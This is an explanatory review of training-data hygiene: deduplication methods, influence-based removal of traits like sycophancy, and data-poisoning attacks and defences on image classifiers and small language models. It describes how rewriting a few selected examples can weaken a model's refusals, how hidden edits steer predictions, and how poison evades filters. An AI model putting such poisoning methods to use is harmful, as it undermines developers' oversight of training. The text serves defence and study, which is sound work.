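To compare wording, deduplication software often splits each document into overlapping runs of a few words. The Jaccard similarity of two documents with sets of runs *A* and *B* is

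J = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

that is, the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs in the two together. "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day" and "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs a day" each contain five runs of three words. They share two of the eight distinct runs, so their similarity is 0.25. A 500-word article with one word changed scores about 0.99 against the original. Rewording therefore hides a short test question from this kind of search much more easily than it hides a web page.

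Comparing every pair in a collection of a billion documents would take about 5 × 10¹⁷ comparisons. A technique called MinHash avoids most of them. It assigns each run a random number and keeps the lowest number in each document. The probability that two documents have the same lowest number is equal to J. The software might repeat this with 100 different sets of random numbers, arrange the results in 20 groups of five, and compare two documents only if they match on an entire group. The probability of that is

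1 − (1 − J⁵)²⁰

which is 99.96 per cent when J is 0.8, 47 per cent when it is 0.5, and 2 per cent for the two sentences about ducks.

Embedding-based deduplication compares documents or images by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. SemDeDup clusters the embeddings, looks for close pairs only within each cluster, and keeps one item from each group of close matches. This can catch rewordings that a search for shared words misses, but it can also flag different questions on the same subject as duplicates.

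### Choosing a threshold

A strict similarity threshold removes only very similar items and leaves many neighbours in the data, while a loose one removes useful examples along with the neighbours. The best value depends on the embedding. A similarity of 0.75 was enough to identify altered pictures in *MONET*, but many pairs of programming tasks above 0.8 were not duplicates.

Suppose a collection of a million documents contains ten rewordings of each of 100 test questions, and the developer wants to remove all 1,000 rewordings. The table assumes a detection rate and a false-alarm rate for each threshold. The last column also assumes that the search misses rewordings independently of each other.

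| Cosine threshold | Rewordings caught | Other documents flagged | Rewordings left | Other documents lost | Questions with no rewording left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40% | 0.001% | 600 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 75% | 0.05% | 250 | 500 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 95% | 1% | 50 | 9,990 | 60 |

At a threshold of 0.7, the search removes more than ten useful documents for every rewording. The developer could have a language model check each flagged document, as Yang and colleagues proposed. If the checker confirms 90 per cent of the real rewordings and wrongly confirms 2 per cent of the other documents, the developer loses about 200 useful documents instead of 9,990. But 145 rewordings now remain in the data, and only about 21 questions have no rewordings left.

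The last column matters because one remaining rewording can be enough to teach the solution, as in the earlier example with three rewordings. In practice, a single rewording among a million documents may have little effect. The search would also probably miss similar rewordings together, so the misses would be concentrated in fewer questions and more questions would have no rewordings left. Still, the share of duplicates removed can be much larger than the drop in their influence.

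### When the neighbours are the useful data

Removing every training example that resembles the test examples can also remove the best training data for the task. In 2022, Hamish Ivison and colleagues took a small number of unlabelled examples from a task and retrieved their nearest neighbours from a large pool of training data for other tasks. Models trained on these neighbours, at most 2 per cent of the pool, did better on 12 of 14 test datasets than a model of similar size trained on the whole pool.

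A broad embedding filter would have discarded this data. That loss may be worth it if the developer wants to measure how a model handles unfamiliar problems. If the developer wants the model to be good at the task, it makes more sense to remove copies and semantic duplicates of the test questions and keep the other neighbours. But closeness alone does not make an example useful, since close non-duplicates lowered scores on logic puzzles.

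### Removing data by its effect on a trait

A developer may want to remove a general trait, such as flattery, rather than the answer to one question. Influence functions usually start from a particular answer, so they can pick out training examples that share its incidental details. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, start from a direction **v** in the network's internal activity that corresponds to the trait. Their score for a training example *z* is

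I(*z*) = ∇*f*ᵥ(*x*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*z*)

where *f*ᵥ(*x*) measures how strongly the trait's direction is active on a test input *x*, ∇ℓ(*z*) is the gradient of the loss on the training example, and H⁻¹ corrects for the curvature of the loss. An ordinary influence function has the same form but uses the gradient of the loss on a test answer in place of ∇*f*ᵥ(*x*).

One test answer recommended violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks and privacy. The ordinary method linked it to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. Concept Influence linked it to groups about crime, conspiracy theories and historical oppression.

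Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence on four datasets, covering opinions, medical advice, code and arithmetic. In each, half the answers were normal and half were bad, such as dangerous advice or wrong sums. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the data, ranked the examples, removed the highest-ranked ones and trained again. A language model then scored the retrained models' answers for "evil" and sycophancy. For evil in the Qwen model, Concept Influence gave the best results on all four datasets. For sycophancy, a simpler method did better on opinions and medical advice.

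They also compared Concept Influence with faster methods. The simplest, the vector filter, takes the dot product of the trait's direction and the model's activity on a training example. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, while Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, not counting the time needed to prepare the curvature correction. The vector filter worked well when the bad examples resembled the trait, but sometimes failed completely on the wrong arithmetic, which does not look evil even if training on it makes a model behave worse.

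On real chat data, the simple vector filter did best. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the English part of OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations, raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5 per cent of examples that the filter ranked as safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. Training on less data may account for part of the improvement in safety, since the evil score generally rose with the amount of data.

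### Rewriting influential examples

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites recent studies in which deleting influential examples, or giving them more weight, often worked little better than doing the same to random examples. Other examples that teach the same behaviour may make up for the deleted ones. Luo and colleagues therefore kept the influential examples but changed their answers.

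They studied whether models decline to answer questions that have no known answer or rest on a false premise. Using influence functions, they ranked each model's fine-tuning examples by their estimated effect on this behaviour. They then took either the 2.5 per cent of examples that most encouraged declining or the 2.5 per cent that most discouraged it, and replaced the answers with statements that the question could not be answered. As a baseline, they did the same to an equal number of random examples. They trained on each version separately from the same starting model, with the data in the same order. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions each model declined to answer.

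| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Most supportive examples rewritten | Most opposed examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Both influential groups beat the random baseline in every model. Deleting the same examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. This may be because, under the first-order formula, deleting an example removes its effect on the target, while rewriting its answer can reverse that effect.

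In OLMo2-1B, rewriting examples chosen by curvature-corrected influence had the largest lasting effect. Most alternatives, including plain gradient similarity, had effects much closer to that of random selection. The models sometimes became too cautious. In OLMo2-7B, rewriting the most opposed examples reduced the share of refusals that were justified from 77.0 to 67.7 per cent.

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests in OLMo2-7B. Rewriting supportive examples to strengthen refusals raised the model's score on HarmBench, a safety test, from 84.1 to 85.9. Its score on XSTest, which checks for needless refusals of harmless requests, fell from 51.6 to 25.2. They attribute this drop to over-refusal. But the score also fell to 25.2 when they rewrote the examples to weaken refusals, so over-refusal may not be the full explanation.

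Rewriting selected examples to weaken refusals lowered the HarmBench score to 41.6, compared with 63.1 for rewriting random examples in the same way. Someone who tampered with a small, well-chosen part of the training data could therefore do considerable damage. However, the rewritten answers openly show the unwanted behaviour, so a developer could find them by reading the data.

### Poison that does not show the behaviour

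Searching training data for an unwanted behaviour fails when no example contains it. The pictures used in clean-label poisoning have correct labels, and the texts that taught a model a secret sequence did not include the sequence. To find such examples, a developer has to know how training on them will change the model.

*Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) used influence functions to make small edits to existing training examples so that training on them would push a model towards a chosen answer. Koh and Liang had done something similar in 2017, when they edited two training pictures at a time and changed a dog-or-fish classifier's answer on 77 per cent of test pictures. Their classifier had a frozen feature extractor, whereas Rosser and colleagues trained the whole network and used the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

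Researchers edited 100 of 45,000 training pictures, or 0.2 per cent, then repeated the last of the network's ten passes over the data. They did this for 200 test pictures, with each of the ten classes in turn as the intended class. The probability of the intended class rose in all 2,000 trials, and the share of trials in which it was the network's top answer rose from 10 to 37 per cent. It started at 10 per cent because, for each picture, one of the ten intended classes was already the network's top answer. If those 200 trials kept their answer, about 30 per cent of the other 1,800 succeeded.

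Random changes of the same size had much less effect, so the direction of the edits mattered. The edits also worked much better than replacing one training picture with a wrongly labelled copy of the target. In some trials they came close to the effect of 100 such copies.

The attack was weak in several other respects:

- Edits made for one type of image network sometimes worked on another, but the effect was smaller and inconsistent.
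- The effect shrank when the network trained for longer on the edited data.
- A small language model trained on a letter-substitution cipher moved towards the intended wrong answer but stayed confident in the right one. In this test, the experimenters changed the embeddings directly, which someone who can only edit text could not do.

Rosser and colleagues also tried real text edits on an 8-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. In each trial, they edited 100 stories to make the model favour one animal's name where another belonged. The intended animal gained more probability than the eight other animals in the test, but the model's top prediction changed at only about 0.1 per cent of the positions tested.

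A content search could miss this kind of tampering. One story was edited to make the model write "cat" where it would normally write "bee", but the edits removed "cat" from the story and added "bee" and "hive". A search for stories that promote cats would not have flagged it. Rosser and colleagues demonstrated the risk for small image classifiers. For language models, their results are only an early warning for now, because they say there is no good evidence that current versions of the attack would survive full training.

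### Looking for outliers and checking labels

Many filters try to find harmful items by looking for outliers, but an attacker can place altered items among normal ones. The altered dog photograph in *Poison Frogs!* had features close to the rest of the data, but most of its neighbours were labelled as fish.

*Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes a filter that finds the *k* nearest neighbours of each training picture in the network's features. It removes the picture if its label is not the most common one among those neighbours. If *n* altered pictures lie close together, each has at most *n* − 1 altered neighbours. Setting *k* above 2*n* makes most of the neighbours clean, so their labels can outnumber those of the altered pictures.

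They compared this check with other filters on two kinds of altered CIFAR-10 images, some with features close to the target's and others with features that surrounded the target's.

| Filter | Found, close to target | Clean pictures removed | Found, surrounding target | Clean pictures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours' labels | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 510 of 510 | 4.3% |
| Distance from the centre of the class | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 509 of 510 | 9.1% |
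| One-class SVM, a standard outlier detector | 168 of 800 | 1.0% | 114 of 510 | 7.1% |
| Random removal | 84 of 800 | 10.0% | 47 of 510 | 10.0% |

A developer does not know how many altered pictures there are, so Peri and colleagues recommend setting *k* to between one and two times the size of the largest class. A smaller value can miss a tight group of altered pictures, while a much larger one removes too many clean pictures. The check was less reliable when the target's class was much smaller than the others, but repeating that class's pictures before the check solved this. They also tested robustness training instead of filtering. It blocked 98.6 per cent of the attacks that surrounded the target but lowered accuracy on other pictures from about 94 to 85 per cent.

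These results come from networks that had first learned their features from clean data. Peri and colleagues acknowledge that the check may fail if altered pictures do not cluster near another class. Gradient matching, for example, can work without placing them there.

An altered item can stand out by being too typical. In *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025) studied an attack that lowers a classifier's overall accuracy with items packed tightly near the centre of the wrong class. They flagged any item whose average distance to its neighbours was unusually small, and found every altered item in MNIST and CIFAR-10 without a false alarm. But they chose the distance threshold that gave the best accuracy in the experiment, which requires knowing which items are altered. A higher threshold flagged many clean pictures, and a lower one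 missed altered ones. The altered items also made up a fifth of the data, far more than in the targeted attacks.

### Which features to check

How well a label check works depends heavily on the network that supplies the features. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tested defences against an attack called FLIP, which changes the labels but not the pictures. A network trained on CIFAR-10 with 3 per cent of the labels changed put 99.7 per cent of pictures from one class into another when they carried a particular pattern.

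Dey and Islam ran the same nearest-neighbour check on three sets of features. They measured how well it separated wrong labels from right ones by AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the attack made the network confuse dogs with cats, the results were:

| Source of the features | AUC |
|---|---|
| The classifier trained on the altered labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, a public network that never saw the labels | 0.967 |
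| The same classifier trained on the correct labels | 0.995 |

The classifier trained on the altered labels had learned features that made those labels look consistent, so checking the labels against those features revealed very little. The last row is only a control, because a developer who already had the correct labels would not need this check.

They then compared defences by retraining the classifier on the data each one kept. In an attack that made trucks look like deer, SPECTRE, a published defence that examines the classifier trained on the altered labels, stopped the attack but deleted 20 per cent of every class. Comparing each picture's DINOv2 features with the average for each class deleted only 6 per cent of the data and produced a classifier that was more accurate on normal pictures and less vulnerable to the attack. For three harder pairs of classes, about a quarter of the attack's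 effect remained.

Better detection did not always make the final model safer. Confident Learning, another method of finding wrong labels, had a higher AUC than the comparison with class averages on two of the four pairs. On dogs and cats, however, it left 2.6 times as much of the attack's effect as the class-average method did. Dey and Islam found that catching more of the wrong labels eventually stopped helping. A fair test of a filter therefore has to include retraining the model, as does a fair test of influence estimates.

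Detecting clean-label poison, whose labels are correct, requires different features from detecting mislabelled examples. An altered dog photograph still looks like a dog, so an independent network may place it among other dogs, where its label looks right. The mismatch appears only in the features of the network under attack or a similar one. A developer who expects wrong labels should therefore check them with an independent network, while one who expects clean-label poison should use the feature extractor that will be frozen during training. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, also notes that pictures imitating the target class can pass label checks, and recommends combining such checks with robust training and inspection of the trained model.

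### What theory proves about targeted poisoning

No filter can guarantee complete protection. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) analyses an attacker who sees both the training set and the target, then changes up to a share η of the training examples to cause an error on the target. The learner sees only the altered data. The result depends on the VC dimension *d* of the set of rules the learner can choose from. This measures how flexible the set is by the largest number of inputs its rules can label in every possible combination.

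Hanneke and colleagues proved in 2022 that if one of the rules is always right, the lowest error a learner can guarantee is proportional to *d*η. If even the best rule makes mistakes, Chornomaz and colleagues show that the attacker can add an error of about √(*d*η), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For *d* = 10 and η = 0.001, these expressions give 0.01 and 0.1, so the attacker can cause much more error when no rule is always right.

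Suppose a training set contains 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, and a learner predicts one further toss by choosing whichever side came up more often. Without an attack, it should be wrong half the time. Now suppose an attacker knows the result of that further toss and can change 1 per cent of the training tosses. The number of heads is usually within 100 of 5,000, so changing 100 tosses is nearly always enough to reverse the majority. The attacker can therefore make the learner wrong about 98 per cent of the time.

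Randomness helps because it removes the sharp switch between predictions. Suppose the learner's probability of predicting heads rises steadily from 0 when 40 per cent of tosses are heads to 1 when 60 per cent are. Changing 1 per cent of the tosses then moves this probability by only 0.05, and the learner is wrong about 55 per cent of the time. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that when even the best rule makes mistakes, a suitable random learner can keep the added error close to the √(*d*η) limit. This holds even if the attacker can see the learner's random choices in advance.

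The lower limit applies to every method of turning the altered data into a prediction, including filtering the data and training on what is left, so a better filter cannot remove it. Outside information, such as records of where each example came from, can help by reducing the share of the data that an attacker can change.

The theory gives little guidance on how vulnerable a particular neural network is. *Infusion* edited 0.2 per cent of the pictures, and at that rate √(*d*η) reaches 1 when the VC dimension *d* is 500. Large networks have far higher VC dimensions, so the bound allows any error rate. The bound also describes the worst case, while the experiments on image classifiers found that some targets were much easier to attack than others.

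### Checking the data or auditing the model

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report that a trait passed into trained models even after the training data was filtered and paraphrased. They suggest auditing the trained model, including its internal activity, as well as checking the data. An audit tests for the behaviour itself, so it can work even if no training example looks suspicious. It is also the only option for a developer who builds on someone else's model and cannot see its training data.

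An audit can miss a behaviour that appears only on certain inputs. The poisoned classifier in *Poison Frogs!* stayed almost as accurate on other pictures, so ordinary testing would probably not have found the problem unless it included the target picture. Testing would probably also miss a response that depends on a secret phrase, unless the tests included that phrase.

Inspecting a model's parameters does not reliably detect poisoning. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) describes three detectors designed to work without knowing the type of attack. None reliably identified the target class of a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10. Adjusting one to catch this attack made it miss others, and it then rated clean models as more suspicious than tampered ones.

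A developer who finds bad behaviour still has to trace and remove its cause. According to *Delta-Influence*, a paper on tracing poisoned data, standard influence functions often fail to identify the training examples responsible. The developer can instead try to make the model unlearn the behaviour, but unlearned material can return after further fine-tuning.

Data checks can catch problems before the model learns from them. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* trained models on data filtered to remove dangerous biological knowledge, then fine-tuned them on 300 million tokens of papers from the field that the test questions came from. The models' scores improved but stayed noticeably below the baseline. Filtering worked here because the developers knew which subject to exclude. It offers less protection against a hidden trait, whose source may have no recognisable subject.

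The evidence supports both checking the data before training and auditing the model afterwards. Before training, developers can remove many known problems with modest effort by recording where the data came from and checking for copies and wrong labels. After training, they can audit the model for effects that those checks missed. If they have a trusted dataset, training a second model on it and comparing the two would help to show whether a suspicious behaviour came from the doubtful data or would have appeared anyway.
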